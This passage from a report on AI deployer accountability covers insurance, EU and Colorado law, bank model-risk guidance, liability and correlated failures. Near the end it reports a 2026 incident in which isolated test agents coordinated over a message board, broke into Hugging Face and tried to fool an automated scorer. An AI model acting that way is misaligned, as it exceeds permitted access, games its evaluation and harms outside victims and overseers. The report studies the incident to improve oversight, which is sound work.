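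Insurers also differ in which deployers they cover, which could confuse a buyer. Before its launch, Testudo said it wouldn't yet cover vendors that customize a model and sell the result, because those vendors already have other insurance. AXA XL's generative AI extension to its cyber policy is mainly for companies that develop and run their own models, and may not apply to those that use a service like ChatGPT. The retailer and its software vendor might therefore need different insurers for the same refund agent.

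A $25 million coverage limit is plenty for a lamp shop but not for a large bank. Price may matter more to the shop. In Jia and colleagues' survey, over 70% of companies with more than 50 employees were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums to cover generative AI, but less than 40% of the smallest companies were. More than 60% of the larger companies also believed their policies already covered it. They may be right in many cases, but a company that thinks it is covered has little reason to submit to an inspection to get coverage.

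### Whether insurance makes anyone safer

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as illegal. It thinks insurers now regulate by withdrawing coverage, when they could be setting standards. The first claim hasn't really been tested. Phillips cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations said they regularly use AI, but many of them probably still have silent coverage, meaning their policies neither mention AI nor exclude it.

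The optimists rely heavily on history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work for or advise AIUC, start with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick. American insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. These examples show that insurers can help spread safety measures, but not how much they contributed. American road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century, but better roads, laws and medicine must have had a lot to do with that.

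Trout (2026) argues more carefully in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepting that moral hazard is real but maintaining that insurance can still reduce harm where companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place. For example, a homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for also protecting the neighbors from fire, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every brick house.

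By that reasoning, insurance should help least with mistaken refunds, because the retailer itself loses the money and so already has a reason to prevent them. It should help more with leaked customer records, where much of the harm falls on customers. Even then, the insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the harm that somebody can make the retailer pay for.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more skeptical. They teach at the University of Minnesota and Tufts University, and their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which insurers have sold since the late 1990s. In their account, it mostly failed to make customers more secure, for several reasons:

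- Insurers lacked data. Companies usually didn't have to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, and attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many premiums.
- They relied on questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its multi-factor login. Most set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.
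- They didn't know which controls worked best. Their own claims records often omitted which ones the victim had in place.
- The lawyers they sent to manage incidents sometimes kept findings out of the record, because an opponent could use them in court. That reduced the victim's liability and made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of this to happen again with AI, except for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to study. They doubt that insurers can model risks like an agent transferring funds incorrectly. They also expect brokers and customers to push for quick, undemanding assessments, as they did in cyber insurance, because an insurer that asks too much loses business to competitors.

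Trout replies that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now continuously scan policyholders' systems for weaknesses, and they broadly agree on requiring some controls, including multi-factor login. AI should also be easier to test than most new technologies. An insurer can fairly cheaply test an AI agent that handles refunds by sending it a thousand fake customers, while a nuclear plant can't be put through repeated trials like this.

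Trout also argues that crude pricing is better than none. Even if premiums depend only on a company's size, industry and amount of AI use, they still rise with AI use, which discourages reckless growth. But this would do little to reward good deployment, since Firm A and Firm B each take 100,000 actions a year and would pay the same. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, but a product can be profitable without making its buyers safer.

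AIUC already requires repeated testing, as Trout recommends. Testudo offers quick quotes and, according to Big I, promised a policy without invasive, time-consuming audits. This is the kind of competition Schwarcz and Wolff warn about. A retailer that can get similar coverage from either will probably choose the one with less paperwork, unless the policy that requires testing is much cheaper or the retailer's customers demand a certificate.

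### What CSIS would change

CSIS accepts most of Schwarcz and Wolff's history but draws a different conclusion. In its view, cyber insurers failed to discipline their customers because they couldn't verify controls and never pooled their data on incidents. It would therefore build both for AI from the start, with four measures:

- The federal government would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary ones anonymously, with some legal protection, as American pilots report near misses. Reports of severe incidents in areas like health care would be mandatory.
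- State regulators would agree on how broad exclusions should be, map what businesses can't insure, and set a date by which insurers must state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring the same for cyber risks in 2019.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses.
- Governments would license independent organizations to verify AI systems, and would help develop standards for them to use.

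The fourth measure addresses the information gap. CSIS suggests that a state insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower premiums, or restore coverage, for systems that pass a licensed verifier's review. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the research. The AI Frontiers essay's objection that companies would pick and pay their own verifiers applies here too. CSIS answers that the verifiers would need a public license, and that an insurer relying on their work would still be risking its own money. The insurer's financial risk is the better answer, because the pollution auditors in Gujarat also had licenses.

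There is more agreement about incident data. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory reporting, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool claims and near misses. The best precedent is probably the Closed Claims Project in anesthesiology, which used insurers' malpractice claims to develop safer practices. According to Trout and colleagues, premiums fell and more doctors could get insurance.

An insurer couldn't price a refund cap from a database of incidents alone. It would also need to know which controls each company had and how many transactions its agents handled, including for companies that had no incident. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose measuring the risk from the records that agents leave of each task. Those records would provide much of the missing detail, but the insurer would then be pricing individual tasks and wouldn't need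 a score for the whole company.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS cites, think these worries are excessive. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right that companies will be able to buy coverage, but Schwarcz and Wolff worry that companies could buy it without becoming any safer.

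### Loss ratios that nobody publishes

Insurers could largely settle this by publishing their loss ratios for customers with and without each control. A loss ratio is the amount an insurer pays in claims divided by the premiums it collects. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 retailers that each pay $10,000 a year, and half of them require a person to approve large refunds. (These numbers are invented.)

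| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims | $4 million | $8 million |
| Loss ratio | 40% | 80% |
| Premium per retailer for a 60% loss ratio | about $6,700 | about $13,300 |

These figures would show that approval predicts smaller claims and that the insurer's prices don't reflect this. Once the insurer charged the prices in the last row, retailers without approval would pay about $6,700 more a year. The premium could give them no larger incentive than that, so a retailer whose approvals would cost $20,000 a year in staff time would still not add them just to get the discount.

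After the price change, both groups would have a loss ratio of 60%, and someone who saw only the ratios might conclude that approval made no difference. The insurer would also have to publish claims per retailer or per transaction to prevent this.

Even then, the retailers that require approval might just be more careful in general. The insurer could test whether its pressure reduces harm by randomly choosing half of the retailers that lack approval, offering them a discount for adding it, and comparing the claims of all those offered the discount, whether or not they accepted, with the claims of the other half. If regulators objected to charging similar customers different prices, the insurer could offer free help with installing the control instead. If the offer led more retailers to add approval and lowered claims, that would be good evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff's view, at least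 for this control.

No AI insurer has published figures like these. Most of the products are less than two years old, and there have been few claims. Insurers also have a commercial reason to keep their claims data private, although Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that old data will soon lose its value to competitors.

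## What the law asks of deployers and what they can deliver

Insurers can put pressure only on companies that want insurance, but lawmakers can order every deployer to control its AI. The EU and Colorado have both tried, but the EU postponed its rules and Colorado repealed its first law before it took effect.

These laws would do little about the retailer's refund agent, because they focus on decisions about things like jobs, credit and health care. But if the retailer also buys a vendor's tool for ranking job applicants, the EU and Colorado both regulate that use.

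### The EU's duties for deployers

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit and policing, and the safety components of products like medical devices. For the hiring tool, the vendor is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the provision, gives the retailer these main duties:

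- **Instructions:** take technical and organizational measures to use the tool as the vendor instructs.
- **Human oversight:** assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- **Input data:** make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the retailer controls it.
- **Monitoring:** watch how the tool performs. If it may present a risk, tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. Report serious incidents immediately.
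- **Logs:** keep those under its control for at least six months.
- **Notice:** tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to decide about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on staff.

Many of these would make good questions for a deployer score, but the Act sets duties without grading how well companies meet them, so a retailer that barely complies has the same legal status as one with excellent controls. For breaking Article 26, an authority could fine the retailer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

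A deployer can also comply without achieving much. If the vendor keeps the logs on its own servers, the retailer may have few to show. A recruiter can have all the authority that Article 26 requires and still be unable to edit the tool's scores, as in the municipal hiring process that Brännström and colleagues examined.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure and for detecting financial fraud. The duty doesn't depend on how many people the system affects, so a private retailer could use the hiring tool on a million applicants without an assessment,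 while a town hall would need one to fill a single job.

The deployer describes how, how long and how often it will use the system, who the system will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case but must update it when the facts change. This is fairly close to an assessment of one deployed system within its operating envelope. But the deployer writes the assessment itself, and although it must send the results to the authority, nobody has to approve them.

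A deployer can also become a provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended Act, in which Article 25 covers this change of role. It can happen in three ways:

1. The retailer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

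The third is the easiest to do by accident. If someone in the personnel department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a risk management process, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the Act, all duties meant for companies that build such systems. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

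### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The duties for hiring tools were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because many of the technical standards companies would follow are still unfinished.

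The postponement could exempt some products for longer than that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a stand-alone system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its hiring tool early and then avoid big changes, which might include safety improvements. AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption anyway.

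The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Even so, White & Case thinks the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work companies must do on high-risk systems.

Many deployers may need the time. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare, describes a common belief that compliance is the vendor's job. Companies often lack evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. These are one adviser's impressions of clients who presumably sought help because they weren't ready.

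### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It came closer than the AI Act to requiring deployers to show that they were well run. A company that used AI for important decisions had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how the AI treated groups such as women or older people. The company also needed a risk management program, which the state would judge partly against published frameworks such as ISO 42001.

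A deployer that met the law's requirements would have had a legal presumption in its favor that it had taken reasonable care. The law thus rewarded good organization, much as a deployer score might. The two laws compare as follows:

| Deployer's duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and after substantial changes | No |
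| Notice that it uses AI in the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of a bad outcome | Yes | Within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

The first law never took effect. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case. On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers decisions from January 1, 2027.

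The new law covers decisions about a person's job, education, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits when an automated tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It excludes routine matters such as customer service triage. If the hiring tool helps the retailer reject an applicant, the retailer must explain what role the tool played. The applicant can then correct factual errors and ask for "meaningful human review".

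Under the law, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to judge it, and must look at the relevant evidence instead of defaulting to the tool's output. A rater could test this by checking how often reviewers reverse the tool's decisions. If a company's reviewers have considered 500 rejections and never reversed one, either the tool is very accurate or the reviewers are defaulting to it.

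Supporters presented the replacement as a compromise. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* argues that a person who loses a job or home because of automated technology deserves to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes, and that the law should provide both without being "onerous" for businesses. The argument has some merit, because an applicant may benefit more from a second review of her application than from a risk program she never sees.

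But the new law is weak at finding patterns across applicants. Suppose the hiring tool rejects 70% of applicants over 50 and 50% of equally qualified younger ones. A rejected 55-year-old could correct a wrong date in her file and ask a person to reconsider. Her file would not show the difference between the two groups, but an impact assessment that compared them might. The strongest objection to relying on these assessments is that companies would have written them themselves, and the defense contractor MORSECORP's score of 104 shows how unreliable an unchecked self-assessment can be.

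Colorado's existing laws against discrimination still apply, and complying with SB 26-189 is not a defense under them. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company generally gets 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one full-time job. That may be enough to answer complaints but not to inspect many deployers.

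The attorney general must also report in January 2028 and January 2029 on actions against developers and deployers, counting the two groups separately. (Colorado's "developers" include vendors of hiring tools.) The figures could show which group the state more often accuses of breaking the law, though they would also reflect whom it chose to investigate.

### Whether Colorado's new law will start on time

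It is still uncertain when enforcement of the law will start. The April court order, a temporary restraining order according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. It bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that enforcement was still suspended. Companies could therefore have legal duties from January 1 that nobody can yet enforce.

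Deployers may also have little time to read the final rules. The attorney general published a draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw objected that this promise wasn't binding and that nobody had defined those violations.

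He also pointed out that the state had published no figures for what compliance would cost. The Chamber has a reason to want delay, since it represents businesses that would pay, but the complaint is fair. Without an estimate, neither side can show whether the rules are too expensive for the protection they give.

The federal government has been pressuring states over their AI laws. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

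### Banks and the models they buy

Banking supervisors have dealt with this problem for longer. American banks have used statistical models for decades for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan, and have bought many of them from vendors. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected a bank to validate its own use of a purchased model even if the vendor kept the code secret.

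In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the principle. It explains that similar models can present different risks at two banks, and that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it. To judge the risk of a model, a bank would roughly:

1. Estimate the inherent risk, which depends on things like the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.
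2. Ask how much depends on the output, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects, and what the model is for.
3. Check the model more thoroughly the more important it is, using experts who are independent enough to challenge it.
4. Compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

When a bank uses a vendor's model, sound practice includes understanding the model's design, the data behind it and its performance. If the bank customizes the model, it should also document and evaluate the changes.

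This is a good precedent for making deployers check what they buy. But a bank can compare a credit model's predictions with thousands of loans that borrowers did or didn't repay. It's harder to score an agent that handles open-ended conversations, because someone has to decide what the right answer was.

The new guidance is also narrow. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Bank guidance on model risk is the oldest working example of deployer responsibility, but the new version doesn't cover generative AI or agents, the systems many people now worry about most, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that this left bankers to sort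 out many of the concerns about agents on their own.

Bank supervisors have begun to fill the gap by asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

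The OCC (2026) followed in November with a framework for its examiners. (It uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following an executive order.) Examiners may classify an AI use by how much harm a failure could do, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, to use the OCC's example.

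That fits the case for assessing each deployed system, since a bank could have one use in the top tier and another in the bottom tier. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework also doesn't create new obligations for banks.

American supervisors do, however, grade each bank as a whole, giving it confidential ratings from 1 (best) to 5, including one for the quality of its management. An examiner who finds that a bank has no list of its AI agents could give it a worse management rating. AI controls could therefore affect an existing grade without a new score for AI deployers. Outsiders couldn't see the grade or separate the effect of AI from everything else in it.

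The Financial Stability Board is working on similar questions internationally. Its 2026 consultation, in which AIUC argued for assessing each use, covers how financial firms adopt AI and deal with suppliers. The Board can recommend practices, but it is up to national authorities to turn them into rules.

### What a vendor has to tell its customers

A retailer can't oversee a hiring tool well without information from the vendor. Here is what it needs and what each law entitles it to:

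| Task | Information needed | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool properly | Intended uses and known limits | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor accuracy | Error rates, including for particular groups | Yes; for groups, when appropriate | Known limits and risks, but no specific figures |
| Retest after an update | Notice of changes | Changes the vendor planned in advance | Yes, if the change matters to the tool's use |
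| Explain a rejection | Main factors behind a ranking | Where applicable | Yes, apart from trade secrets |
| Investigate independently | Access to the model and training data | No | No |

Colorado requires a vendor to tell customers within a reasonable time about any update likely to materially affect the tool's results. This notice is especially useful because a careful retailer would then know when to test again. But "reasonable time" could mean after the update, and a notice doesn't help much if the retailer has no test to run.

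The retailer may also lack information about the model underlying the vendor's tool. The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build systems on it. If the vendor built its tool on such a model, the documentation goes to the vendor, and the retailer gets only what the vendor passes on.

In Colorado, the developer may have no obligations to the vendor. The law exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. It also exempts companies that make a component without knowing it will be used in a tool for such decisions. These exemptions are reasonable because a developer can't document every use of its model. But if the developer replaces the model and the rankings change, the vendor may have to find out by testing.

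Colorado requires the retailer to give applicants certain details about the tool only to the extent that the vendor provides them. A fair deployer score would need a similar rule. It could mark a control as "unknown because of the vendor" instead of as a failure when the vendor withholds the information. A buyer comparing products would want to know which vendors caused the most unknowns.

### Who pays when a tool goes wrong

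Contracts usually leave the deployer with most of the financial risk. CSIS noted that OpenAI's terms cap most claims at twelve months' fees. If a retailer pays $2,000 a month for a model under similar terms and a defect in the model causes $500,000 in losses, the retailer could normally recover at most $24,000, or less than 5% of its losses.

Developers have a good reason for these caps. A company that charges $24,000 a year can't control what the customer connects to its model, and it would have to charge far more if it covered every possible loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small shop will probably have to accept the standard terms.

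The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the loss. In this example, fixing the defect would save the retailer $500,000, but would save the developer at most $24,000 in payments to that retailer, plus any damage to its reputation. This is an argument for placing some legal duties on developers, as the AI Now Institute's statement recommended in 2023.

Under Colorado's new law, a contract can't make an employer reimburse a vendor for the vendor's share of fault when a hiring tool leads to unlawful discrimination. The court divides fault between the two according to what each did. The law refers to terms that "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless", and lawyers could argue about whether an ordinary liability cap has that effect. The law doesn't stop either company from buying insurance.

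A vendor that properly documented its tool is not liable for uses it didn't intend, advertise or agree to. If the retailer bought the tool to schedule interviews but used it to reject applicants, the retailer alone would be at fault for that use. The law therefore gives deployers a reason to stay within something like an operating envelope.

A cap in a contract between two companies also doesn't bind the people their software affects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the defendant is the vendor, not the employers that used its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and didn't get any of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

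Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims continue. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated their traditional job of screening applicants to it.

In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to turn down about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. These early rulings let the claims proceed but didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

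The case is a problem for scoring only the companies that use a product. A rater could visit hundreds of employers, find well-trained recruiters at each, and still miss a bias in the ranking software they all use. Grading a general model wouldn't reveal the bias either if it came from how the vendor built the ranking. Assessing the vendor's product would have the best chance of finding it. The employers' settings would still matter, since one employer might read every application while another rejects everyone below a cutoff.

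### The burden on small firms

Smaller companies get some relief, but much of it is for those that build AI systems. The Omnibus extended several of the AI Act's concessions to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in annual turnover or at most €129 million in assets. These companies can use simpler technical documentation and a lighter quality management system, but documentation and quality management are mostly duties of providers. A lamp shop that only uses a hiring tool has neither duty, and these concessions don't ease its duties on oversight, monitoring and logs.

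The limits on fines do help small companies, whose fines are capped at the lower of the two maximums instead of the higher. A shop with €2 million in revenue would risk at most €60,000 for breaking Article 26, rather than €15 million.

Colorado's first law exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and impact assessments. The new law has no exemption based on size, but its duties grow more in line with use. Suppose a shop rejects 600 applicants a year with the help of a tool, 5% ask for a human review, and each review takes half an hour. That comes to 15 hours a year. An impact assessment might take 80 hours however many people apply, which is eight minutes per applicant for the shop and about half a second for a company with 600,000 applicants. (These numbers are invented.)

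A vendor could spread such fixed costs across its customers by testing its hiring tool once for differences between groups, having an outsider check the result, and giving every customer the same report. The small shop would then mainly have to check what only it can know: whether its own job requirements are sensible, who can overrule a ranking, and whether that person ever does.

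## Failures shared by many deployers and the largest harms

A vendor can test its hiring tool once and give every customer the same report, but any fault the test misses also reaches every customer. Some of the largest harms from AI may not involve an ordinary deployer.

### The same average, a different worst year

Correlated losses strike many organizations at once because they share a cause, such as one defective model. Imagine 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million. Together they expect to lose 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. That is true whether their failures are unrelated or all come from one model that fails everywhere on the same day. But the two cases look very different from year to year:

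| | Unrelated failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation (typical spread) | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Years with no loss at all | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Loss to expect about once a century | $18 million | $1 billion |

An insurer that covered all 1,000 and charged $15 million a year in total would do well in the first case. Claims would exceed premiums in about one year out of 20, and usually not by much. In the second case it would probably make money for decades and then owe 67 years' worth of premiums at once.

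An accurate rater would give each deployer the same score in both cases, because its chance of a $1 million loss is 1% either way. Past incidents wouldn't help much to distinguish the cases either. With one shared failure, there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 companies go ten years without a loss.

Using more than one model would make the largest loss less likely. If half the deployers used a second model that failed independently of the first, the expected loss would still be $10 million, but a $500 million loss would come in about 2% of years and the full $1 billion loss only about once in 10,000 years. A retailer that switched to the less popular model would still have a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so it has no reason of its own to switch. Deployer scores could make things worse if they rewarded companies for choosing the model with the best grade, because more companies would then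 use the same one.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which didn't involve an AI model. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, a firm that insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, and thought insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that.

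CrowdStrike's customers had bought its software to protect themselves, and a rater would probably have given them credit for this control, even though it was also a weakness they all shared.

The customers differed in how well they recovered. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals got back to normal sooner. A deployer score could therefore be useful for shared failures if the rater asked how long the company could manage without its supplier. For the refund agent, the rater might check whether staff can still process refunds themselves, or whether the retailer has tested a second model.

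A faulty model might also be harder to notice than a crashed computer. If an update made AI agents refund slightly too much money, thousands of shops could lose money for weeks before anyone connected the losses.

### Measuring dependence on one model

Estimating a shared loss requires knowing which deployers depend on which models and suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for financial firms already covers reliance on a few suppliers, common models and correlated behavior, according to AIUC's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AIUC wants the Board to connect these topics by having firms and authorities monitor common exposures, using indicators such as how many institutions use the same model.

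Each bank would list the models behind its agents, and a supervisor would combine the lists and work through scenarios, such as what would happen to payments if one widely used model became unavailable for three days. AIUC also proposes that incident reports use common categories, including the source of the failure and the suppliers involved. If ten banks reported odd payments in the same week and all named the same model version, the supervisor could investigate that version first.

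An insurer could do something similar by adding up its policy limits for each model. If 900 of its customers use one model and each has a $1 million policy, a single defect could cost the insurer up to $900 million. Insurers already track the houses they cover on one stretch of coast in roughly this way, but models are harder to track because a software vendor can switch models without telling the retailer that holds the policy.

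CSIS thinks no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of a failure shared by many deployers. It compares the risk to terrorism or a pandemic, because spreading policies across unrelated businesses doesn't help if they all fail together.

### A break-in with no customer

Some harms happen before a model reaches any deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Its agents broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model the company had never meant to release.

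OpenAI gave outside investigators access to more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they seem to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

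Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the investigation, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. They didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say any important removal is noted in it.

A deployer score would have been of little use here. Hugging Face was the victim, and its own use of AI had nothing to do with the attack. A rater who examined OpenAI's products would have seen stronger safeguards than the agents faced, because OpenAI had run the tests with fewer of them to find out what the models could do.

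But the incident does support examining organizations as well as models. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. An audit of the developer could have examined how teams share warnings and whether internal tests get the same monitoring as products.

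### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can run it on their own computers. The developer can't see what they do or cut off their access by closing an account.

Many of these users are ordinary deployers. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A rater could assess that firm like any other, and its customers or insurer might insist on an assessment. It is less clear whether the American developer would owe anything to a patient who got bad advice from the chatbot.

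A criminal who downloads the same model has no customers to reassure and won't ask for a certificate. If 100,000 people use a model and a scoring system covers 99.9% of them, it misses 100. Those 100 add little to the total harm from mistaken refunds, which depends mostly on the other users, but missing them matters a great deal if one person could use the model to attack a hospital. The people who avoid scoring probably include most of those who would want to carry out such an attack.

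Open models may soon be good enough to make this a serious problem. In August, OpenAI wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that within six to twelve months, many other companies would have models comparable to its Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Those companies might release their models without safeguards against misuse. It has now been six months since that prediction.

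An assessor's last good opportunity to act is before the developer publishes the weights. After that, society has to rely on measures such as fixing vulnerable software and policing the people who attack it.

### Harm larger than the company's assets

A deployer can also cause far more harm than it can pay for. In an invented example, a small software vendor has $10 million in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the vendor can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year.

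Suppose a control that costs $50,000 a year would halve the risk, preventing $500,000 of expected damage a year. It would save the vendor only $5,000 a year, so the vendor has no financial reason to buy it. Legal scholars call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can't make it pay more than it has. A good rater could still notice that the control was missing. But if the score is an insurance price and the vendor buys $5 million of coverage, the price will reflect only the first $5 million of damage.

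The outsiders may also live in another country. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one false statement, it was unclear which country's courts and laws would apply. A disaster that affected millions of people in several countries could cause more damage than any single government could compensate.

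### Deciding who gets a dangerous capability

All this suggests that the largest harms are mostly for developers to address. But one way AI companies have dealt with a very dangerous capability is by judging their customers.

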